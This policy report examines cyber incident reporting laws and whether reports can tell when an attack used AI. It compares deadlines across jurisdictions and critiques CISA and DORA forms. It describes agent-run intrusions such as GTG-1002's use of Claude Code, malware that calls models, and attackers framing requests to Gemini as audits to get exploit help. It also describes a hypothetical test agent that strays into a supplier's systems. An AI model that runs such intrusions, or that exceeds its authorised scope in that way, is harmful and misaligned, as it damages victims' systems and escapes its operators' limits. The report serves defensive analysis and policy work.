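# Incident reporting that can tell when a cyberattack was AI-enabled

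## What an incident report is, and what makes an attack AI-enabled

A cyber incident report is an organisation's account of a breach of its computer security, given to a public authority or to the people affected. Many countries have laws or rules, called reporting regimes, that require hospitals, banks, power companies and other organisations to file a report when a breach is serious enough. A typical report covers when the intrusion began, how the attacker got in and what damage followed. It rarely covers whether the attacker used artificial intelligence (AI), although attackers now use AI to write malicious code, imitate voices and, in some cases, run an intrusion with little human direction.

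### From an alert to a filed report

Most reports start as entries in a log. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an "event" as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Monitoring software filters events down to a number that people can review. Analysts discard the false alarms and compare the rest with criteria that the organisation set in advance. If the criteria are met, the organisation declares an incident. NIST's definition of an incident, taken from federal law, covers anything that, "without lawful authority", endangers or is about to endanger the secrecy, accuracy or accessibility of data or of a computer system. It also covers any actual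 or imminent breach of the law or of security rules. It does not mention an attacker or anyone's intentions.

The responders then work out the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause, and search other machines for the same traces. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips this search may underestimate the incident and leave the attacker active elsewhere. They also advise responders to record what they find and do, and to protect those records from alteration. The records later also serve as compliance evidence, meaning proof for an authority that the report was timely, complete and true.

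An organisation must report a declared incident only if it meets the reporting regime's threshold, usually a test of harm or size. The Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023), a model for governments, recommends leaving out events that do little or no harm, such as a failed login, because too many reports bury the important ones. Once an incident passes the threshold, the organisation must report it by a deadline, which often falls long before the investigation ends. Many regimes therefore accept staged reports, with an early warning first and fuller accounts later. Evidence about AI tends to come in the later stages, since it often depends on a close study of the attacker's code or on records that another company holds.

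The framework includes a sample report from a fictional manufacturer, Acme Corp. Attackers entered Acme's network on 10 February 2022 through a known flaw in its remote-access appliance, moved to the server that manages user accounts, and began their ransom operation on 18 February. Acme reported the attack the next day. These entries would be the same if the attack had been carried out by an AI agent, an AI model that can use tools to act in several steps without a person directing each one.

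The response to a report depends on the authority that receives it. The authority may advise the victim or send responders, and it may warn similar organisations that they could also be attacked. It can add the case to the statistics it uses to track trends and estimate harm. Some authorities also enforce the rules, and can penalise a company that reported late or protected its systems badly. Filing a report does not oblige the police to open a case, and the framework advises authorities to say so clearly beforehand.

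Warnings and statistics both require reports that analysts can compare, and two kinds of technical detail help them do so. An indicator of compromise is a trace of an intrusion, such as an internet address, a domain name or a file's fingerprint, and another organisation can search its own systems for it the same day. MITRE ATT&CK, "the MITRE catalogue" from here, is a public list of attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage) and techniques (their methods), each with an identity number, such as T1566 for phishing. An attacker can swap an internet address in minutes but changes methods less readily, so two victims may recognise the same campaign by its methods even if they have no indicator in common. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rewrote its reporting form in November 2026. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec,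 2026) explains that the new questions use MITRE terms so that analysts can connect reports from different organisations and warn other potential targets.

### Four ways in which AI enters an attack

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack that an AI system helped prepare or carry out. Most recent cases involve large language models, which generate text and computer code. A model's developer is the company that trained it, and its provider is the company that runs it for users and holds the records of their use. One company is often both, but not with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without leaving a record with the developer.

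The first kind of AI-enabled attack uses AI in preparation. The attacker asks a model to write malicious code, draft a deceptive message or research a target, and then attacks by ordinary means. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, which develops Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The sample comes from one provider and leaves out accounts whose activity Anthropic could not describe in enough detail, so the percentages describe known misuse of Claude, not cyberattacks in general.

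In the second kind of attack, the victim sees or hears the AI's output directly, such as a cloned voice, a fake video or a fluent message in a colleague's style. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that NIST's example is spear-phishing, a deceptive approach tailored to one person, which AI makes more realistic. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a pro-Russian campaign that appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists. That campaign was propaganda, not an intrusion, but using a cloned voice to deceive a payments clerk by phone would be an attack of this kind. A phishing email written by a model belongs to both kinds. The practical difference is that victims of the second kind have the AI's output and can hand it over.

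The third kind is malware that calls a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program analyzed by Google, sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models. The model returns an action and a position, and the program performs the tap or swipe. Google was both the developer and the provider of the model, and it disabled the assets behind the activity. PromptLock, a research prototype of ransomware, uses OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b instead. SonicWall, a security company, found that PromptLock sends the model fixed plain-language instructions and runs the scripts that come back. PromptLock's interface suits a model running on the attacker's own hardware, in which case OpenAI would have no account to close and no log to search.

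How far this third kind has spread is uncertain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported in November 2025 that attackers had begun using such malware in active operations. Other examples may never have reached a victim. There is no evidence that MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware code, has been used in an attack, and The Hacker News (2025) said it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences.

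In the fourth kind, an AI agent carries out the intrusion itself. The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributes to an actor it labels GTG-1002. The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to open-source tools for testing network security. The agent then ran the commands, read the results and chose the next step, from scouting the target to copying data out. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its incident-response arm, Mandiant, later found a framework that went further by exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

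A case belongs to this fourth kind when the agent acts on the victim's systems. Having an agent in the attacker's toolkit is not enough. Four fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study had misused Claude Code, most of them to build things before the attack. The MITRE catalogue does not capture this difference well. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, a profile that dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study could match, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way the agent chained the techniques together. As of June 2026 the catalogue had no number for chaining, so a report that listed only GTG-1002's techniques, however accurately, would have made it look ordinary.

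### Attacks on AI, and intrusions that nobody ordered

AI can also be the thing under attack. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define an AI security incident as one that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Their examples include poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data a model learns from, and model stealing. None of this requires the attacker to use AI: a thief who copies a company's model with a stolen password has attacked an AI system with no AI at all. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project keeps the two apart in the same way, with one heading for the security of AI systems, another for AI-enabled attacks and a third for AI-enabled defence. (The project's page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the draft of December 2025 used "AI", which matters to anyone searching for it.)

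An attack can both target an AI system and use one. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed attackers trying to get Gemini's help finding flaws in a router by telling it to act as a security expert and describing the work as an audit. Gemini's provider might treat this attempt to manipulate an AI system as a separate incident, while for the router's owner the AI is only the attacker's tool. One operation can thus produce two reports with different victims, and a single "AI involved" checkbox would not distinguish them.

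A harder case is an intrusion by an AI system that no one told to attack. Suppose a company tests its own defences with an AI agent, and the agent follows a network connection into the systems of a supplier that never agreed to the test. The supplier has suffered an incident under NIST's definition, because the agent jeopardised its systems without lawful authority, and its logs may look much like those of a criminal intrusion. But there is no attacker in the usual sense, so the useful questions are who ran the agent, what task they gave it and what limits they set. Such cases need their own category, because counting them as AI-enabled attacks would inflate the figures for crime, and leaving them out would hide failures that model developers especially need to know about. However, a victim will often be unable to choose that category in the first days.

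Intent does not always separate these cases clearly. Guru and colleagues describe an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and unintentionally ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. The user was directing the agent but had not asked for an attack.

### How much AI is enough

An attacker might use a chatbot to translate one email, run a script that a coding assistant half wrote, or use a conventional vulnerability scanner that its seller advertises as "AI". Whether these attacks are AI-enabled depends on how much AI involvement the term requires, and there are three competing tests. Under the any-use test, AI must have done some of the work. Under the material-contribution test, AI must have made a real difference to the attack's success, speed or reach. Under the strictest test, which lawyers call "but for", an attack counts only if it would not have happened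 without AI.

| Case | Any use | Material contribution | Would not have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot translates one email | Yes | Only if the email was the way in and its fluency mattered | Rarely; other translators exist |
| Coding assistant writes half a script | Yes | If the attack depended on that script | Rarely; the attacker could copy or buy one |
| Fixed-rule scanner sold as "AI" | No | No | No |
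| Agent runs most of the intrusion, as with GTG-1002 | Yes | Yes | Disputable |

The scanner fails before any of the three tests apply, because it isn't AI. Bieringer and colleagues, following the OECD, treat a system as AI if it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A scanner that runs through a fixed list of checks infers nothing, even if it is marketed as AI. It is just as easy to overlook AI that was used. GTG-1002's agent worked through conventional open-source tools, so a victim who identified only the tools would have missed the AI operating them.

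The any-use test has the advantage of resting on a plain fact, but it may soon cover almost every attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers, like ordinary users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. Once most attackers consult a chatbot as routinely as a search engine, an authority will learn very little from a "yes".

Material contribution is closer to what people usually mean by an AI-enabled attack, but victims are badly placed to judge it. Guru and colleagues could try because Anthropic holds the records of what the attackers asked for. Their risk score adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They don't multiply these components because a single zero would then make the whole score zero. Similarly, a victim who cannot judge the AI's contribution should be able to mark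 that part of an incident report "unknown" without turning the whole answer into a "no".

Applying the but-for test means judging what would have happened if the attacker had no AI, which cannot be established from logs. The nearest thing to a clear case is APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to a model to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google's analysts judged that the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance", but a group with money could hire people to do the work. The answer also depends on whether the test is applied to a whole campaign or to the attack on each target. A mass campaign might have gone ahead without AI against a hundred targets, in which case the attack on the thousandth happened only because AI made it cheap. GTG-1002 is disputable in the same way as APT45, because a large enough human team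 could presumably have done the work, but it is much less clear that this attacker would have assembled one.

The any-use definition is the workable one for the person filling in the form, as long as the report also records which part of the work the AI did. Readers of the reports can then apply a stricter test, using evidence the victim didn't have.

Authorities need different parts of that detail for different purposes. To warn others, they need to know the kind of attack, because finance staff can guard against a cloned voice by calling back on a known number, while network staff can look for the outgoing connection from malware that calls a model. To allocate defence, they need to know whether AI mostly speeds up familiar techniques, which favours faster patching, or whether agents now move through networks faster than human responders can react, which favours automated detection and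 containment. To set policy on models, they need to know whether the harm comes through hosted models, where a provider can close an account, or through open-weight ones, where no one can. Much of the current evidence comes from companies that run models or sell security, and each sees only some of the attacks. Anthropic sees the misuse of Claude, and Google sees the misuse of Gemini and the intrusions that Mandiant investigates. An authority that collected reports from victims in every sector would see attacks regardless of which model the attacker had used.

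## When a report is due and what triggers it

No authority yet collects reports from victims in every sector. Each regime covers certain organisations and certain kinds of harm, so a company may have to file a dozen reports for one intrusion and none for another carried out with the same tools. Most American rules apply to particular industries. The European Union has four broad laws that overlap: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data, the NIS2 directive on essential services, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) on finance, and the Cyber Resilience Act on products that contain software. Britain, India, China and Australia have their own rules.

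| Regime and provision | Who must report | Threshold | Clock starts when the organisation | First deadline | Later stages | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, 6 U.S.C. 681b) | Larger organisations in 16 sectors, some others of any size (as proposed) | "Substantial" incident; any ransom payment after a ransomware attack | Reasonably believes the incident has occurred; pays | 72 hours; 24 hours for payments | Updates when substantial new facts emerge | CISA | Not yet binding |
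| US listed companies (SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | Companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Material to investors | Decides that the incident is material | 4 business days | Amendment for required facts missing at first | The public, through the SEC | In force since December 2023 |
| US health data (HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.400–414) | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Breach of unsecured health data, unless compromise is improbable | Discovers the breach, or should have | 60 days | Breaches of under 500 people: yearly return | Patients, the federal health department, sometimes the media | In force |
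| New York finance (23 NYCRR 500.17) | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Likely material harm, ransomware in a material part of the systems, or a duty to notify another authority | Determines that an incident has occurred; pays | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Updates; reasons for paying within 30 days | Department of Financial Services | In force |
| US banks (12 CFR 53, 225, 304) | Banks | Material disruption, actual or reasonably likely | Determines that this has happened | 36 hours | None | The bank's main federal regulator | In force since 2022 |
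| EU personal data (GDPR, Art. 33–34) | Anyone who controls personal data | Any breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Becomes aware | 72 hours | Further facts in phases | Data-protection authority; the people affected if the risk is high | In force; changes proposed |
| EU essential services (NIS2, Art. 23) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | Becomes aware | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report a month after that notice | National response team or authority | In force through national laws, some of them late |
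| EU finance (DORA, Art. 19) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and others | "Major" technology incident | Classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month later | National financial supervisor | In force since January 2025 |
| EU digital products (Cyber Resilience Act, Art. 14) | Manufacturers | Flaw under active exploitation, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Becomes aware | 24 hours | 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix, or a month after the notice of an incident | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | In force since 11 September 2026 |
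| UK essential services (NIS Regulations 2018) | Energy, transport, health, water and some digital services | Significant impact on the service | Becomes aware | 72 hours | None fixed | Sector regulator | In force; replacement pending |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same, plus data centres, managed service providers and others | Significant impact, actual or likely | Becomes aware | 24 hours | 72 hours | Regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Still a bill in late November |
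| India (CERT-In directions, April 2022) | Service providers, data centres, companies, government bodies | Any of 20 listed types of incident | Notices the incident or hears of it | 6 hours | Further facts within a reasonable time | CERT-In, the national response team | In force since June 2022 |
| China (incident reporting measures, 2025) | Network operators | "Relatively major" or worse | Finds that the incident reaches that grade | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Final report within 30 days of the end of the response | Sector authority and police, or provincial cyberspace office | In force since 1 November 2025 |
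| Australian critical infrastructure (SOCI Act 2018, Part 2B) | Operators of critical assets | Significant impact on availability; other relevant impact | Becomes aware | 12 hours; 72 hours | Written record after an oral report | Australian Signals Directorate | In force |
| Australian ransom payments (Cyber Security Act 2024) | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and critical infrastructure | Any ransom payment | Pays, or learns of the payment | 72 hours | None fixed | Australian Signals Directorate | In force since May 2025 |

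### Rules that are still changing

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022, but nobody has to file under it until CISA publishes its final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, after which the government set a new target of September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, 2026, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*), and it was still waiting for review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

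The law fixes the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, so they are safe to plan around, but the rule's scope is still uncertain. The 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, including hospitals and 72,000 defence contractors, by an estimate Poireault quotes. Wiley warns in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the government has not released the final text and that nobody outside government knows how far CISA changed the draft.

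NIS2 is a directive, so organisations follow the national law that puts it into effect. Governments had until October 2024 to adopt those laws, and several missed the deadline; Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. A group with subsidiaries in several member states has to check each country's version.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was nearly through Parliament when the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require an initial notice within 24 hours, ahead of the existing 72-hour one, and extend the rules to data centres, companies that control large electrical loads, and about 1,000 providers of outsourced IT services. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the British trade association ADS, adds that twelve regulators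 could also designate "critical suppliers". Many of the reforms will need secondary legislation even after the bill becomes law, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

### What starts the clock

New York's 72-hour deadline and the GDPR's can end on different days for the same intrusion because they start from different events. New York's runs from when an organisation determines that an incident has occurred, and the GDPR's from when it becomes aware that personal data has been compromised. European data-protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that this has happened. They allow a short investigation first, but an organisation cannot delay the deadline by declining to investigate.

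The more a deadline's start depends on the organisation's own judgement, the more room there is for delay. Under the SEC's rule, a listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That decision could take weeks, so the rule requires the company to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, though a company and a regulator may disagree about what is reasonable. DORA limits the delay with a second deadline. A payment firm must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, however long classification takes. If the incident becomes major only later, the four hours run from that point. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, starts the clock on the day an organisation would have found the breach with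 reasonable diligence, even if it found the breach later.

Short deadlines also limit what a report can contain. After one hour in China or six in India, responders may know little beyond which machines stopped working. Evidence of AI use usually has to wait for a later report, and not every regime requires one. NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Chinese measures all require a final report. A US bank has to notify its regulator within 36 hours, which it can do by phone, and doesn't have to report again unless the regulator follows up.

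### One intrusion, from Monday at 09:00

An imaginary payments company is listed in New York. Its Irish subsidiary is a licensed payment firm, its German subsidiary rents out cloud servers, and its American subsidiary holds a New York financial licence and processes bills for hospitals. At 09:00 in Frankfurt on Monday 7 December 2026, the security team confirms that an intruder has administrator rights on systems that all three subsidiaries share, which is enough access to cause severe disruption.

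At 15:00 the Irish subsidiary classifies the incident as major, and the American subsidiary determines that it has a reportable incident. On Tuesday at 11:00 investigators find that the intruder copied customers' records, including those of hospital patients. On Wednesday evening the executives decide that the incident is material. On Thursday at 18:00 the American subsidiary pays a ransom.

| Due (Frankfurt time) | Report | Counted from |
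|---|---|---|
| Monday 19:00 | DORA: first notice to the Irish central bank | Classification, Monday 15:00 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | NIS2: early warning to the German authorities | Awareness, Monday 09:00 |
| Thursday 09:00 | NIS2: fuller notification | Awareness, Monday 09:00 |
| Thursday 15:00 | New York: notice of the incident | Determination, Monday 15:00 |
| Thursday 19:00 | DORA: intermediate report | First notice, if filed on Monday at 19:00 |
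| Friday 11:00 | GDPR: notice to the data-protection authority | Discovery of the copied records, Tuesday 11:00 |
| Friday 18:00 | New York: notice of the ransom payment | Payment, Thursday 18:00 |
| Tuesday 15 December | SEC: public disclosure | Materiality decision, Wednesday 9 December |
| Saturday 9 January | New York: written reasons for paying | Payment |
| About 10 January | NIS2 and DORA: final reports | The reports filed on Thursday 10 December |
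| Saturday 6 February | HIPAA: notice to the hospitals, if they have not had it already | Discovery, Tuesday 8 December |

That makes twelve filings. The GDPR entry is the most open to dispute. If the systems obviously held personal data and the intruder could read it, an authority might say the company was aware on Monday morning, which would move the deadline to Thursday at 09:00. A careful company would file by then and add details later, as the GDPR allows. HIPAA's 60 days are also an outer limit, because the company must notify the hospitals without unreasonable delay.

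If CIRCIA's final rule were in force and covered the American subsidiary, the company would probably also owe CISA a report by Thursday and another, about the ransom, by Friday at 18:00. An Indian office affected by the same intrusion would have had to report by 15:00 on Monday. A Chinese subsidiary with a serious enough incident would have had to report by 13:00 that day, or by 10:00 if it ran critical infrastructure.

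If an AI agent carried out the whole intrusion, the Irish subsidiary would be unlikely to know that on Monday evening. The investigators might suspect it by Friday if commands had arrived at a pace no person could sustain. They would not have had time to test that suspicion for any filing before the final reports in January, which go to the Irish and German authorities. The New York regulator would learn of it only if the company thought it worth an update. Investors and patients would probably never hear of it.

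### Attempts to merge the reports

Companies complain about having to file so many reports, and governments partly agree. A 2023 review by the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. CIRCIA partly addresses this by letting an organisation avoid reporting twice if it already files substantially similar information with another agency in a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How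 well it fits will depend on how many agencies sign such agreements.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would create a single entry point for reports, run by ENISA. An organisation would file once, and the system would pass the report to every authority entitled to it. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, this would cover reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, and the rules on electronic identity and on the physical resilience of critical services. A manufacturer's report under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information. The package would also raise the GDPR's threshold, so that companies would notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

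The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council kept the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline but replaced the single EU entry point with one in each member state. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) mentions an EU-level information point alongside the national entry points. In the example above, the Irish and German subsidiaries would then still file in two places, though each could use one national entry point for several laws.

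None of this is law. The European Parliament has to settle its own position before talks with the Council can begin. Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP (*Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Organisations should keep working to the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold.

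A single reporting portal does not give companies a single deadline or form. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that simplification "cannot stop at the portal". It wants a single template and aligned timelines, because the current timelines push companies into filing premature updates. With a common template, one question about AI would give comparable answers across several laws, whereas today someone would have to add the question to each regime separately.

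### Thresholds measure harm, with few exceptions

None of these regimes makes the attacker's use of AI a reason to report. A hospital that loses its appointment system for two days has probably suffered a reportable incident under NIS2, whether the cause was an AI agent, a human attacker or a faulty software update. If an AI agent probes the same hospital for a week without success, the hospital owes no report. CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA likewise counts a substantial loss of data or service as reportable "regardless of cause".

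Some thresholds refer to how an attack happened. New York's covers ransomware in a material part of a firm's systems, even if the firm restores everything from backups within the hour. Under the CIRCIA proposal, unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or supplier would be enough to trigger a report. Under DORA, malicious access to a critical service counts as major if it could lead to data loss, however many customers are affected. Lawmakers can therefore write an attack method into a threshold when they think it matters. Congress instructed CISA to consider the "sophistication or novelty of the tactics" when defining reportable incidents, which is the nearest any of these laws comes to the question of AI, but CISA's proposed definition contains no such test.

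Leaving AI out of the trigger makes practical sense. A victim knows from the ransom note that it has suffered a ransomware attack, but it often cannot tell whether AI wrote the malware or chose the next command. That may take months to establish, if anyone ever does, so a duty to report within 72 hours cannot sensibly depend on it. A report that is due anyway can still include a question about AI, because the victim can answer "unknown".

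India's list comes closest to an exception. Most of its 20 incident types describe events, such as phishing, defacement or the targeted scanning of critical networks, but one covers attacks on systems related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. That entry covers an attack by an AI agent only if the attack hits an AI system.

Britain may still change its reporting rules. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its bill that would help it understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry are to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their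 platforms. If that description is right, the amendment affects AI companies, whose duties are a separate matter, and does not change the threshold at which a hacked hospital must report.

### What the thresholds leave out

The number of reports an authority receives is the number of attacks on covered organisations, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the share of successful attacks that do enough harm to pass the reporting threshold. AI could change the first two numbers a great deal without changing the result. Suppose every successful attack passes the threshold. In one year there are 10,000 attacks and 1% succeed, so the authority receives 100 reports. The next year AI makes attacks easier to launch and there are 50,000, but most are clumsy and only 0.2% succeed. The authority again receives 100 reports, even though attacks have increased fivefold.

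Many small losses can also go unreported. For cloud providers and similar companies, the Commission's 2024 regulation under NIS2 sets one financial threshold at €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If an AI-run fraud takes €2,000 from each of a thousand such companies, the total is €2 million, but none of them has to report on financial grounds. The regulation counts repeated incidents together if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly pass the financial test, but it adds up only the losses of a single company. One would expect AI to encourage cheap, widely spread attacks like this, which the rule misses.

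The American electricity industry shows how large the gap can be. Utilities recorded no reportable cybersecurity incidents in 2016 under the standard then in force, while a government response team for industrial systems handled 59 incidents in the energy sector that year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the energy sector includes more than the electricity grid. But in 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the grid, concluded that the reporting threshold might understate the true scale of the threat and ordered a change. Since 2021, as well as successful attacks, utilities have had to report attempts to compromise certain important systems, and must do so by the end of the next day.

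In December 2026 the White House also pressed regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing, out of concern that the government knows too little about mounting threats, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). NIS2 provides for voluntary reports of near misses. Voluntary reports are useful for warnings, since one good description of a new attack may be enough to protect others. They are poor for statistics, because organisations that volunteer tend to have a security team with time to write, and an increase in reports may only mean that more organisations chose to share.

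### The case for narrow thresholds

An obvious objection is that too many reports bury the important ones. A large company's firewall may block thousands of probes in a day, and reporting them all would also be expensive. Victims would have to write reports while the people who understand the attack are also trying to stop it. This burden is heaviest for small organisations, which is why the CIRCIA proposal would exempt many of them. Companies are already worried about faster reporting of serious incidents alone, as in SC Media UK's headline *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*.

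This is a strong argument against requiring urgent reports of minor incidents, but a much weaker one against counting them. HIPAA already separates the two. A clinic reports a breach affecting 500 or more people to the federal health department within 60 days, but logs smaller ones and submits them after the end of the year. The GDPR requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those too minor to report, and to show the record to the authority if asked, but nobody routinely pools those records. An authority could request them from a random sample of organisations once a year, and would learn more about small attacks than it does from voluntary reports.

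Failed attacks are harder to count because someone has to decide what qualifies as an attempt. The electricity standard leaves each utility to write its own criteria, so one may report a suspicious login that another ignores, and their figures cannot safely be added together. A common definition limited to attempts that got past a first line of defence would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would miss attacks stopped at the firewall, which may include most of the crude automated ones.

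The Digital Omnibus would move in the opposite direction by requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The GDPR now covers organisations of every size and nearly every breach of personal data, so it is the EU regime most likely to bring in a report from a small firm that lost a few hundred customer records to a caller using a cloned voice. Many of those reports would stop under the new threshold. Authorities would have fewer reports to read and small firms would save money, but Europe would lose sight of small, low-cost attacks just as AI makes them easier to commit. If the high-risk threshold survives the negotiations, a yearly sample of the breach records that firms must already keep would recover some of that information at little cost.

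## What reports ask and what evidence must back them

Hardly any reporting form has a field for the attacker's use of AI, so reports include it only if the reporter thinks to mention it. Even an authority with all of Europe's breach records would therefore learn little about how attackers use AI.

### CISA's new form

On 9 November 2026 CISA replaced the online form American organisations use to report incidents. Mascellino notes that for now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else. CISA had set out its questions earlier in the year in a draft, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*.

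A reporter first gives the reason for filing and states whether the report is new or updates an earlier one. The reporter then gives contact details, the industry, a short summary and one or more incident types, chosen from malware, human or technical error, hacking, social engineering (tricking people), insider misuse and "other". Next, the reporter grades the effect on public health and safety on a five-step scale. The lowest step combines "no impact" with "unknown impact", so a reporter who has not looked gives the same answer as one who looked and found nothing. A question about AI use that combined "no" with "unknown" would likewise fail to separate attacks found to be free of AI from attacks that nobody had checked.

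The technical questions are written more carefully. Reporters can select the attacker's techniques from the MITRE catalogue, choose from a shorter list of tactics, or state that they have none to report yet. They list indicators of compromise and link each one to a technique where they can. They also give the flaws the attacker exploited and the date and time of first access, and may answer "unknown at this time" to either. Naming the attacker and attaching logs or an outside firm's analysis are optional.

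None of these questions concerns AI. Accounts of the live form describe the same kinds of incident and use of MITRE terms, and do not mention an AI question. A reporter who knows that an agent ran the intrusion can write so in the summary or the description of techniques, but CISA cannot easily count such remarks because one reporter may write "AI", another "LLM", a third "automated tool" and a federal agency "super intelligence". If a report does not mention AI, CISA cannot tell whether the reporter looked for it.

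The form also does not collect malicious code, which is some of the best evidence. Pogorelec explains that a reporter files first, then sends any code through a separate form, quoting the incident number. An analyst with a copy of the code can check whether it calls an AI model, but some busy victims will probably never fill out the second form.

Changing the questions is slow. CISA first invited comments in October 2024, two years before the launch, according to its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, the justification that American agencies must give for collecting information from the public. It received three comments, none about AI. One commenter wanted to know how well prepared victims had been, and another wanted people filing reports to say whether they held certain network logs. CISA agreed to both requests, but the 2026 draft has no section on either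 subject. The third commenter asked for fewer questions, and CISA partly agreed.

That last request is the main argument against adding an AI question. The new form takes about 30 minutes, including the time to gather information, and the Cyber Threat Alliance and Institute for Security and Technology warn that longer forms discourage voluntary reports. They propose giving every reporter a short set of core questions and showing others only where they apply. CISA's form already works this way, so most reporters would need to see at most one question about AI.

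CIRCIA may offer the best opportunity to ask about AI. According to CISA's justification, mandatory reports under that law will use a separate form. The law lists what those reports must contain, including the attacker's techniques and any identifying information about the attacker. AI is not on the list, but CISA has not yet published the final questions.

### Europe's bank forms and a common format

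European financial firms use the EU's DORA templates, which have one part for each of the three reporting stages. The first part covers when the firm detected and classified the incident and why it counts as major. The second covers the attacker's methods and the incident's effects, and the third covers causes, repairs and costs.

| Subject | CISA's draft | DORA templates | Where a reporter could mention AI |
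|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Malware, error, hacking, social engineering, insider misuse, other | Cybersecurity, process failure, system failure, external event, payment-related, other | Under "other", though AI is not a type of incident |
| Attacker's method | MITRE techniques or tactics, with an optional description | Ten choices, such as phishing, ransomware, supply-chain attack and "other" | CISA's description; DORA's text box for "other" |
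| Technical traces | Indicators, with a note on the context of each | Indicators, where they apply | The note, if an indicator is a model provider's address |
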